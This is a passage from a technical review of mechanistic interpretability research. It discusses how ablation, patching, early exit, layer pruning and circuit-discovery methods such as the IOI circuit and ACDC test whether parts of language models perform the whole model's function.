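Earlier researchers had ablated selective neurons to see whether those neurons mattered, and got conflicting results. Such tests can be misleading if several neurons carry the same information. Leavitt and Morcos instead trained networks from scratch with an extra term in the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity. In one network, they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2 percentage points. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 points. Increasing selectivity made every network worse. They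 also found no sign that selectivity had shifted from single neurons to combinations of neurons.

This shows that a network can learn to classify images without selective neurons. It doesn't show that the selective neurons in an ordinary network contribute nothing, since a network trained under a penalty may solve the task in another way. But it does mean that a neuron's selectivity score is weak evidence of whether the neuron matters. As Leavitt and Morcos note, a neuron with some information about many classes would get a low score.

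### Why one neuron may serve many functions

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts examples from the image classifier ResNet50, where one neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall walking birds and combination locks.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation. A network that needs to represent more features than it has neurons can give each feature its own direction in activation space and let the directions overlap slightly, which they call superposition. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a large network has room for a great many features.

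They demonstrated this with a small network that had to store five features in two numbers. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. If the first arrow lies along the first axis, the five features change the number on that axis by these amounts:

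$$1,\quad 0.31,\quad -0.81,\quad -0.81,\quad 0.31$$

Every feature affects this number, so it can't be matched to any single one. The overlap also causes errors. When only the first feature is active, its neighbour appears to be active at 0.31. The network can tolerate this because rare features seldom occur together, and it can filter out small values.

Superposition is well established in toy networks but less so in language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons for all its features. Some neurons in language models may only appear to encode unrelated concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that most of the neurons that respond to both meanings of a word like "bank" encode the word itself.

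A polysemantic neuron is a poor candidate for a component with a single function. A direction across many neurons may be a better one, which is why researchers use methods such as sparse autoencoders to find these directions.

### Reading an attention head from its weights

Observing a head on a sample of prompts can miss functions that the sample doesn't bring out. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, avoid this with a method called MAPS, which doesn't run the model at all. It multiplies three matrices:

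$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

$E$ is the embedding table, $U$ is the unembedding matrix, and $W_{VO}$ is the matrix the head applies to what it reads before adding the result to the residual stream. $M$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The row for "France" gives the score the head would add to each token if it attended to "France". If "Paris" scores highly in that row, "Cairo" scores highly in the row for "Egypt", and so on, the head maps countries to their capitals.

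Elhelo and Geva tested 20 such relations in six language models. A head's score for a relation is the share of known pairs for which the right token is among the top few in its row, usually the top 10 (25 in the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies). They then ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and looked at which tokens each head promoted. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores from the weights had a correlation of 0.85 with these results for country to capital. For finding a word's last letter, the correlation was 0.67 when they made the head attend only to the word, and 0.36 when the head could also attend to the rest of the prompt. $M$ shows what a head would write after attending to a token, but a different matrix determines where the head attends.

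Setting the outputs of the heads with the highest scores to zero cut accuracy on questions about capitals from 97% to 0%, while zeroing random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on unrelated tasks hardly changed. Zeroing the heads for comparatives, such as "fast" to "faster", also cut accuracy on unrelated tasks, from 92% to 63%, so some of those heads probably had other functions. In smaller models, a single head tended to implement more relations.

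An attention head that maps "France" to "Paris" comes closer than most units to doing what the whole model does on a task. But Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation, such as country to capital, even if the right answer is among its top ten outputs for only 15% of the pairs. Meeting that threshold suggests that the head has a role in the task, but is far from enough to show that it could replace the model.

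### Heads that cause the answer and heads that represent the concept

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model may answer "dirty". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads responsible. They recorded each head's average output on prompts like this one, then ran the model on prompts with the example answers shuffled so that they showed no pattern. In these runs, they replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

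"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" reports an experiment on GPT-J, which has 448 attention heads. The researchers took the 10 heads with the largest effects and added up their average outputs on each task to get one vector per task, which they call a function vector. They then gave the model a word with no examples and added the vector to the residual stream in layer 9. Average accuracy across six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%.

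Todd and colleagues say that the vector triggers a task, such as finding antonyms or translating words, but doesn't perform it. Its effect drops sharply when they add it in late layers, which suggests that the model needs the layers before those to work out the answer. In the role sense, the function of these heads is to signal to the rest of the model which task to do.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, asked whether the same heads represent the concept itself. If a head represents the concept "opposite", its output should be similar whether the examples are in English, French or a multiple-choice quiz. They tested seven concepts in three formats and ranked every head by how similar its outputs were across formats for prompts that shared a concept. They also ranked the heads by their causal effect, as Todd and colleagues had done.

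The two rankings shared none of their top five heads in any of the four models, and between 0 and 4 of their top 20. In Llama 3.1 70B, they shared 6 of their top 100. Two random sets of 100 from the model's 5,120 heads would share about 2, so the rankings are slightly related, but their top heads are mostly different.

The researchers then used each kind of head to push a model towards giving the antonym of "salty" instead of translating it into French. A function vector taken from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One taken from multiple-choice examples mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points, because it carried the format as well as the concept. A vector built from the concept heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points with English examples and 35 with multiple-choice ones. The two methods therefore give different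 answers about which heads are responsible for antonyms.

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads with human brain activity in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*. People and 17 language models completed abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA followed by B. The researchers scored each head by how closely its responses to eight patterns matched the electrical activity recorded from people's scalps. These scores were almost unrelated to the heads' causal effects on the answer, with an average rank correlation of 0.017.

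They next removed heads in order of each score and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing the same number of random heads. Removing the heads with the greatest causal effects lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than random removal, while removing the brain-like heads lowered it by up to 12.8 points more. The causal ranking had an advantage because the researchers chose those heads for their effects on this same task. The comparison with random heads is more informative, and it shows that the brain-like heads contribute something in most models. One common type of brain-like head attends to the odd symbol out, as people's eyes do. Removing 800 heads of this type from Llama 3.1 70B lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads usually lowered it to below 50%.

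### Whether the first layers can do the whole job

*Layer-Level Control of Language Model Execution in Agent Frameworks* (2026) used the logit lens to read predictions from the intermediate layers of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, on 5,000 prompts. The table shows how often a layer's top token matched the full model's.

| Layers run | Agreement with the full model |
|---|---|
| 18 | 0% |
| 24 | 1.38% |
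| 30 | 12.82% |
| 33 | 63.40% |
| 35 | 78.42% |

Stopping just one layer early changed the prediction on more than a fifth of the prompts.

Stopping a model after its first layers directly tests whether a part can do what the whole does. Each component only adds to the residual stream, so stopping early is the same as setting the outputs of all later heads and MLPs to zero. If the first layers matched the full model on some task with only the original unembedding attached, they would be a standalone circuit for that task.

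Low agreement doesn't prove that the information is missing from the intermediate state, because the unembedding may be unable to read it. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, compared ways of reading predictions from layer 12 of a 24-layer model. He counted a predicted token as acceptable if it was among the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the full model's probability. With the original unembedding, at most 1.4% of tokens were acceptable. When he trained a matrix to translate the intermediate state first, between 61% and 78% were. But the matrix was specific to its training text. One trained on prose got 66% on prose and 17% on code.

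Kaplan studied early exit, which saves computation by producing a token from an intermediate layer when confidence in the prediction there is high enough. Otherwise, the remaining layers run too. On arithmetic word problems, a 7-billion-parameter model with an exit halfway through produced 69% of its tokens early, and 87% of the early predictions were acceptable. But it solved only 12 of 60 problems, while the full model solved all 60. Answers were about 200 tokens long, and perhaps five of those tokens contained the result, so mistakes in them hardly affected the overall percentage of acceptable predictions. Even the 12 correct answers overstate what half the network can do alone, because the full network produced the other 31% of the tokens. When Kaplan made a smaller model produce every token from its middle layer, the text typically became incoherent after about eight tokens, because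 each mistake became part of the input for the next prediction.

Early exit also seems to work less well in newer models. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) simulated an ideal exit rule that was given in advance the similarity between each layer's logits and the final ones. When a small loss of accuracy was allowed, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.69% of its computation on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, compared with 0.18% for Llama 3 8B and 0.10% for Qwen3-8B. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was an exception at 7.26%. The simulation used the models' own unembeddings, so a trained readout might allow more skipping.

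Another approach is to remove middle or later layers but keep the last one. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of layers whose output was similar to their input. They could remove up to about half the layers of Llama 2 70B before its MMLU score collapsed. They usually retrained the shortened model a little, but this improved MMLU scores only modestly. On this exam, then, part of the model scored almost as well as the whole. Removing any layers worsened performance on reasoning tasks, including mathematical problems.

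Later work supports this contrast. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 79.3% to 0.9%. Retraining the shortened model on the original's answers raised the score only to 51.5%. Mistakes that build up over a long answer don't fully explain the problem, because removing single layers near the middle also made the model worse at questions like "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", where the researchers checked only the first token of the answer.

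*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B could change the current prediction a great deal but had little effect on predictions for later tokens. These later layers seem mainly to refine the choice of the next token. That refinement may matter less in a multiple-choice exam, where a rough choice may be good enough, than in a calculation, where one wrong digit can spoil the answer.

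A truncated network counts as performing the whole model's function only if it works without trained additions or help from the full model, and only on tasks where its final answers match the full model's. The MMLU result comes closest to meeting this standard, although it compares scores rather than individual answers. A retrained network may be just as useful in practice, but it is a new network rather than a part of the original.

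### Dividing the credit

Instead of looking for one unit that does the job, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, divide the credit among all of a network's units using the Shapley value from game theory. A unit's Shapley value is how much performance improves when that unit is switched on, averaged over every order in which the units could be switched on one at a time. The values add up to the difference between the full network's performance and its performance with every unit off.

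In the language model Mixtral 8x7B, each of the 32 layers has eight blocks called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. Dixit and colleagues found one expert in the first layer that mattered for all the tasks they tried. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16%, while removing the other seven in that layer made no significant difference. On school mathematics problems, removing the 70 least important of the 256 experts lowered accuracy by 14%, and removing the 40 most important lowered it to zero.

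No expert gets all the credit, but the shares don't show how the experts depend on one another. Suppose a network has two units and either one alone can do what the whole network does. The unit added first gets all the credit, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of one half. The values are the same if the network needs both units, because the unit added second then gets all the credit, even though neither can do the task alone.

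For the role sense of function, observation is useful for finding candidates, but researchers have to intervene to find out whether a candidate contributes anything. For the algorithm sense, MAPS can reveal one step, such as turning a country into its capital, but not how the model combines that step with others. For the input-output sense, observation is better at ruling claims out than confirming them. When Kaplan replaced his trained matrix with a small neural network that had three times as many parameters, the share of acceptable tokens rose only from 63.8% to 64.5%, which suggests that the middle layer didn't contain the missing information. A decoder's success is weaker evidence, partly because decoders can extract information even from networks with random weights.

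## Evidence from removing a part

The most common way to intervene on a candidate component is to ablate it and see what goes wrong. A head doesn't necessarily do IOI just because the model can't complete IOI prompts without it. A lamp goes out when someone removes the fuse, but the fuse gives no light. A head may also contribute to the task even if the model can complete the prompts without it, just as Cummins's left kidney had a function even though he could have managed without it.

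A part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives with only that part working. Ablating a part tests whether it is necessary, but a part that does what the whole does must be sufficient. Two very small networks show that a part can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary.

### Two networks small enough to check completely

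The first network comes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). Its input $X$ is 0 or 1, two units copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B$$

The output therefore always equals $X$. The table gives the output for every possible ablation, first with the removed units set to 0 and then with them set to 1.

| Units removed | Output if set to 0 | Output if set to 1 |
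|---|---|---|
| None | $X$ | $X$ |
| A | $X$ | always 1 |
| B | $X$ | always 1 |
| A and B | always 0 | always 1 |

Zero-ablating either unit, A or B, doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input. Someone who tested the units one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though each can produce the right output on its own. This is a case of overdetermination, in which several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. Preferring smaller circuits doesn't help decide whether A or B is "the" circuit, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

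Setting the removed unit to 1 gives the opposite result, because it forces the output to 1 and so makes both units look necessary. Resample ablation gives a mixture of the two results. If 0 and 1 are equally common inputs, resampling one unit makes the output wrong a quarter of the time.

Hadad and colleagues provide the second network. It has three hidden units, two of which apply the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

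$$v_1 = \text{ReLU}(x), \quad v_2 = \text{ReLU}(x), \quad v_3 = x, \qquad y = v_1 - v_2 + v_3$$

For inputs from 0 to 1, the first two terms cancel and the output is $x$. Zero ablation has these effects:

| Units removed | Output | Same as the whole? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $x$ | Yes |
| $v_1$ | $0$ | No |
| $v_2$ | $2x$ | No |
| $v_3$ | $0$ | No |
| $v_1$ and $v_2$ | $x$ | Yes |
| $v_1$ and $v_3$ | $-x$ | No |
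| $v_2$ and $v_3$ | $x$ | Yes |
| All three | $0$ | No |

Removing any one unit makes the output wrong, so all three look necessary. But $v_2$ doesn't do what the network does, because on its own it produces $-x$. Removing it matters only because it was cancelling $v_1$. $v_3$ alone computes exactly what the whole network computes, but a search that tried removing one unit at a time would not reveal this, because it would keep all three units.

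On this range, $v_1$ alone also gives the right output. But for negative inputs, $v_1$ outputs 0 and the network outputs $x$, so $v_3$ is the only single unit that matches the network for all numbers.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Trained models contain redundancy like that of the first network. Wang and colleagues identified three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small, which attend to the right name in an IOI prompt and copy it to the output. When they ablated these heads, the model still did the task fairly well, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, began to contribute more.

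Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backups compensate. In the intact model, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong one's by 2.57 on their prompts. Removing all three name movers reduced this margin only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise helped preserve the margin, the researchers removed the name movers again but kept the backups' outputs as they were in the intact model. The margin then fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

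Backups like these are hard to spot in an intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation and gradient as a useless component, and the same lack of effect when ablated. They therefore rank heads by how much more their removal matters after the name movers are removed. A randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score they computed from the intact model alone. When they instead removed other trios of heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, which is worse than chance. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

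Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text with nothing ablated, although the word "backup" suggests that they do nothing until needed. The heads also began to copy names on IOI prompts when the researchers gave them the same input that the name movers receive. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both groups respond to the same signal in the residual stream, and that the name movers, which come earlier, usually remove the signal once they have copied the name.

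### The hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and applied resample ablation to one whole attention layer or one MLP at a time.

Researchers compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred token with its total effect, which is how much that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let all the later layers react. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since the ablation also deprives later layers of information they might need.

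When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. They named this after the Hydra of Greek myth, which grew new heads to replace severed ones. Some late MLPs, which normally push down the score of the model's preferred token, also pushed it down less. These two reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the reaction was very predictable from the layer's direct effect, which explained 92% of the variation.

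Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2's backups resulted from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Chinchilla 7B also has backups but was trained without dropout, so there must be at least one other cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss, but they didn't test this.

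Rushing and Nanda then ablated single attention heads in several families of models, using general text instead of a narrow task. They defined self-repair as the difference between a head's direct contribution and what the model loses without it. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head. On average, repair was seldom complete. Ablation can therefore still detect most of the important heads, but it may misjudge moderately important ones.

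### Repair without a replacement

Self-repair of 0.3 doesn't mean that another component has taken over 0.3 of the work. Some of it can come from normalisation. Before the unembedding, a transformer divides the final residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component reacts, the right token's logit $\ell$ changes by

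$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

where $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's contribution drops from 0.5 to 0, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. More than half of the expected loss has disappeared, although no other head or MLP has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda examined a head in the last layer of a small model, Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most. The residual stream shrank on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Averaging over each model's heads, they estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. This figure is rough because they limited the share for each token to between 0 and 100%, and because elsewhere in the paper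 they describe the 30% as a share of the repair, which is a different quantity.

Normalisation seems to matter less in some other cases. When Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed, the IOI backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked in four larger models. The percentages again measure different things, but they suggest that other components' reactions often contribute more to self-repair than normalisation does.

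Even when a later component does react to a removal, it may not be taking over the removed component's function. Suppose that component P adds 1 to a logit and that a later component, N, responds to P by subtracting 0.7. Removing P also stops N from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda's measure would count the 0.7 as self-repair, even though N has only stopped counteracting P and hasn't taken over its function. They found neurons that behave like N in the last MLP layer of several models. On more than 40% of the tokens they tested in Llama 7B, the neuron that repaired most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect.

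Ahmad and colleagues think that this kind of opposition explains self-repair in general. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each model accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. Instead of simply deleting these neurons, they moved them in steps from their normal value towards the value they would have on an otherwise identical statement with the opposite truth value. At each step, they measured how much later units contributed to the right answer. For most units, the results lay close to a straight line:

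$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $E$ is a unit's contribution, and $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the altered neurons favour neither answer, and −1 when they have the values for the opposite statement. "Own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the altered neurons. If a backup switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 later units that the altered neurons could affect, 68 had a reliable slope. 52 of those slopes were negative, so those units contributed more as the signal got weaker. The same method on GPT-2 small's IOI circuit gave a straight line for seven of the ten heads it could test, all with negative slopes.

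This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least on the true-or-false task. It also fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the IOI backups respond more strongly as researchers remove more of the name movers. But something could still take over without a sudden switch. The IOI backups together were already adding 0.57 to the margin in the intact model, and they added 1.68 after the ablation. They seem to have increased their support rather than stopped opposing the answer, although these figures count only their direct effects.

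Both reactions can happen together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed ten "retrieval heads" from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup response grew with each removal, while the heads that normally suppress copying lost almost all their strength.

Components also oppose one another in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbouring layers partly undo each other's contributions in five of seven families of language models. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The paper didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the IOI backups, but in the other models it makes a layer's contribution harder to estimate.

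If another component takes over when one is removed, the model contains a second part that can do at least some of the job. Performance may also recover only because another component stops opposing the removed one. In that case, there may be no second part that can do the job, and the removed component's net contribution was smaller than its direct effect suggested.

### Finding a fact and editing it

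Researchers have also tried to find where a model stores a fact. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues developed a method called causal tracing. They added noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored activations from a run without noise, a few at a time, to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring the activations of MLPs in the middle layers had some of the strongest effects. Because of this result, they edited the weights of one of these MLPs to change the model's answer.

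Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work and found that it mostly didn't for the language model GPT-J. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little effect, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did. They then redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing more closely. Even in the most favourable version, the tracing result explained only about 3% of the variation in success beyond what the choice of layer explained.

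The first toy network shows how this can happen. Setting A to 0 has no effect on the output, but an edit that fixes A at 1 makes the output 1 on every input. Ablation tests only whether the output depends on what A normally carries, so it doesn't show whether an edit to A can override everything else. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the related point that patching a component has a definite, measurable effect, but a large effect doesn't establish that the mechanism is located there, because the network may have several pathways that can produce the behaviour.

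Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) replied in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that location does matter if researchers identify it better. They looked for the components that retrieve a fact by examining what the intermediate activations represented as well as how they affected the output. Edits to those components worked across more ways of asking for the fact, and further training was less likely to bring the old answer back. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch (2025) examined whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. In their example, the best possible edits at randomly chosen places changed the model's behaviour as effectively as adjusting the whole model.

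These results are compatible. Changing an answer is easy enough that success is only weak evidence of where the model stored the original. An edit that also works for rephrased questions and persists after retraining is better evidence, but it is not evidence that the edited part could answer the question by itself.

### Double dissociation

An ablation may harm one task and spare another because the removed part serves the first task, or because the first task is harder and almost any damage would affect it first. Neuropsychologists try to rule out the second explanation by looking for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs task 1 but not task 2 and another injury does the reverse. A difference in difficulty can't easily explain both results. In the classic example, damage to Broca's area mainly impairs producing speech, while damage to Wernicke's area mainly impairs understanding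 it.

It is a further step to conclude that each task has its own part. Consider a network with three units, $u$, $v$ and $w$, that each output 1 when a signal is present and 0 when it is absent. The network has to report the signal in two tasks, and it does so in each when a weighted total reaches 3:

- **Task 1:** $2u + v + w \ge 3$
- **Task 2:** $u + 2v + w \ge 3$

With the signal present, zero ablation gives these totals:

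| Unit removed | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, works | 4, works |
| $u$ | 2, fails | 3, works |
| $v$ | 3, works | 2, fails |
| $w$ | 3, works | 3, works |

Removing $u$ ruins only task 1 and removing $v$ ruins only task 2, which is a perfect double dissociation, even though every unit contributes to both tasks. The dissociation arises because the tasks weight the same units differently. Unit $u$ can't do task 1 alone because its total would be only 2, and the same is true of $v$ and task 2. Together, $u$ and $v$ can do both tasks (last row), so the network doesn't need a separate part for each.

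David Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) reports a similar result in networks trained to derive the meanings of words from their spellings. Damaging one set of connections made the networks worse at abstract words than at concrete ones, while severe damage to another set did the opposite. The two sets belonged to different pathways, but neither was reserved for one kind of word. Concrete words had richer meanings in these networks, so they relied more on the second set, which turned a rough first guess at a meaning into an exact one.

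A double dissociation is still useful evidence about roles, because it shows that two tasks don't depend on the same components to the same degree. Elhelo and Geva's experiment on capital cities provides half of one: zeroing the relevant heads ruined performance on that task but not on unrelated ones. The other half would be a set of heads whose removal ruins performance on one of those unrelated tasks but not on capital cities. Even with both halves, the experiment would not test whether either set of heads could do its task without the rest of the model.

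## Evidence from keeping a part and disabling the rest

The main evidence that a circuit does what the whole model does comes from experiments that keep the circuit running and ablate the rest of the model. The best-known example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small.

### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on an IOI prompt but replaced what one head sends directly to the logits with what it would send on a prompt with three unrelated names. If the right name's lead over the wrong one then fell sharply, the head was contributing directly to the answer. They call this path patching because it changes only what travels along one path from the head. They then looked for heads that affect the heads they had already found, and continued back to the first layer. This gave them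 26 heads in seven groups. The table describes what each group does on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name has already occurred |
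| Induction heads | 4 | Produce a similar signal by another route, using what the previous token heads wrote at "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last word, "to", pick up this signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Contribute more when the name movers are missing |

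Wang and colleagues tested several of these descriptions separately. To check that the name movers copy names, for example, they calculated what each one would write if it attended only to one name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") carry two signals, one for which name occurs twice and one for where it first occurred. To separate these, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts in which one or both signals were wrong. The right name's average lead was then close to

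$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. Similarly, $t$ is 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it gives a random name and −1 if it gives the other name in the prompt. With both signals reversed, the model favoured the wrong name by 3.16. GPT-2 small therefore relies more on where the repeated name is than on what it is. The simple procedure of listing the names and removing any repeats gives the right answers, but it leaves out this greater reliance on position.

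### How closely the circuit matches the model

Let $F(M)$ be the right name's average lead in the full model, and $F(C)$ its average lead when the circuit runs with its complement ablated. On Wang and colleagues' definition, the circuit is faithful if

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. Under mean ablation, the circuit's lead was 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56. This is a percentage of the average lead, not of the prompts that the circuit gets right, and it doesn't show whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model.

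The researchers let each head in the circuit run normally only at certain words, such as the second "John", and also replaced its output with the mean at all other positions. The combinations of head and position that they left running make up 1.1% of the total, but this count excludes the MLPs, which all ran at every position.

A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, matched the model better, with an average lead within 0.1 of the model's. It is therefore a better choice than the 26 heads for someone who only wants a part that does what GPT-2 small does on these prompts. Wang and colleagues wanted to account for everything the model uses for the task, so they added two more criteria.

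### Completeness and minimality

A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. Wang and colleagues test this by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model, and checking that the two still behave alike. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $C \setminus K$ means the circuit without $K$.

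The network with two copying units, A and B, shows that a faithful circuit can be incomplete. Its output is 1 if either copy is 1. Unit A alone gives the right output even when B is set to 0, so A is a faithful circuit. Removing A from both the circuit and the network leaves an empty circuit, which always outputs 0 and is right for half of the inputs, while the network still has B and is always right. If $F$ is the share of right answers, the incompleteness score is 0.5, so A isn't complete.

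The IOI circuit has about 67 million subsets of heads, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave low scores. But when they built subsets one head at a time to maximize the score, it reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's normal lead. (The match with the other 87% is a coincidence.) The model and the circuit behaved very differently without those heads, so the model must contain something relevant that the circuit lacks.

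Minimality means that every head in the circuit is needed. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. In other words, removing $v$ should make a difference once $K$ has gone. The set $K$ is there to deal with redundancy, since removing A from the two-unit network has no effect unless B has gone too. All 26 heads changed the lead by at least 1% of its normal value, but for some heads the change was tiny. Removing one of the backup name movers only reduced the lead from 0.45 to 0.41, in a circuit that had already lost most of its lead.

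A circuit can meet all three criteria and still contain a smaller circuit that also meets them. Niels and Iván show this with a network that adds the outputs of three nodes. Node A gives the right answer, and the other two always output −1 and +1. Those two outputs cancel, so the network gives the right answer with or without that pair of nodes.

| Circuit | Score | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
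|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, −1 and +1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and +1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The whole network is automatically faithful and complete. It is also minimal on this definition, because removing any single node makes the answer wrong. Yet A alone is enough, because −1 and +1 cancel out. More oddly, in the middle row, removing a node from an "incomplete" circuit makes it complete. The result also depends on how researchers divide up the network. If they treat −1 and +1 as one node that always outputs 0, the whole network is no longer minimal.

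Niels and Iván suggest that a minimality test should remove groups of nodes as well as single ones. They also point out that a complete circuit has to include all the backup heads, which researchers may or may not want. The claim that a part does what the whole does requires faithfulness but not completeness. Completeness supports the further claim that nothing else in the model contributes to the task.

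### How algorithms find circuits

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which removes edges instead of whole heads. It starts with the full computational graph and works back from the output. At each edge, it replaces the information that one component passes to another with the information from a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names. If this increases the mismatch with the full model by less than a threshold $\tau$, the algorithm removes the edge for good:

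$$D(M, C \text{ without the edge}) - D(M, C) < \tau$$

Here $C$ is the part of the graph not yet removed, and $D$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

ACDC decides on one edge at a time, so the order can change the result. In the network with units A and B, zero-ablating A first has no effect, so the algorithm would remove A and then have to keep B. If it tested B first, it would remove B and keep A. Conmy and colleagues found that order mattered in one of their experiments. ACDC is also slow because it has to test every edge, and a larger model such as CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million edges.

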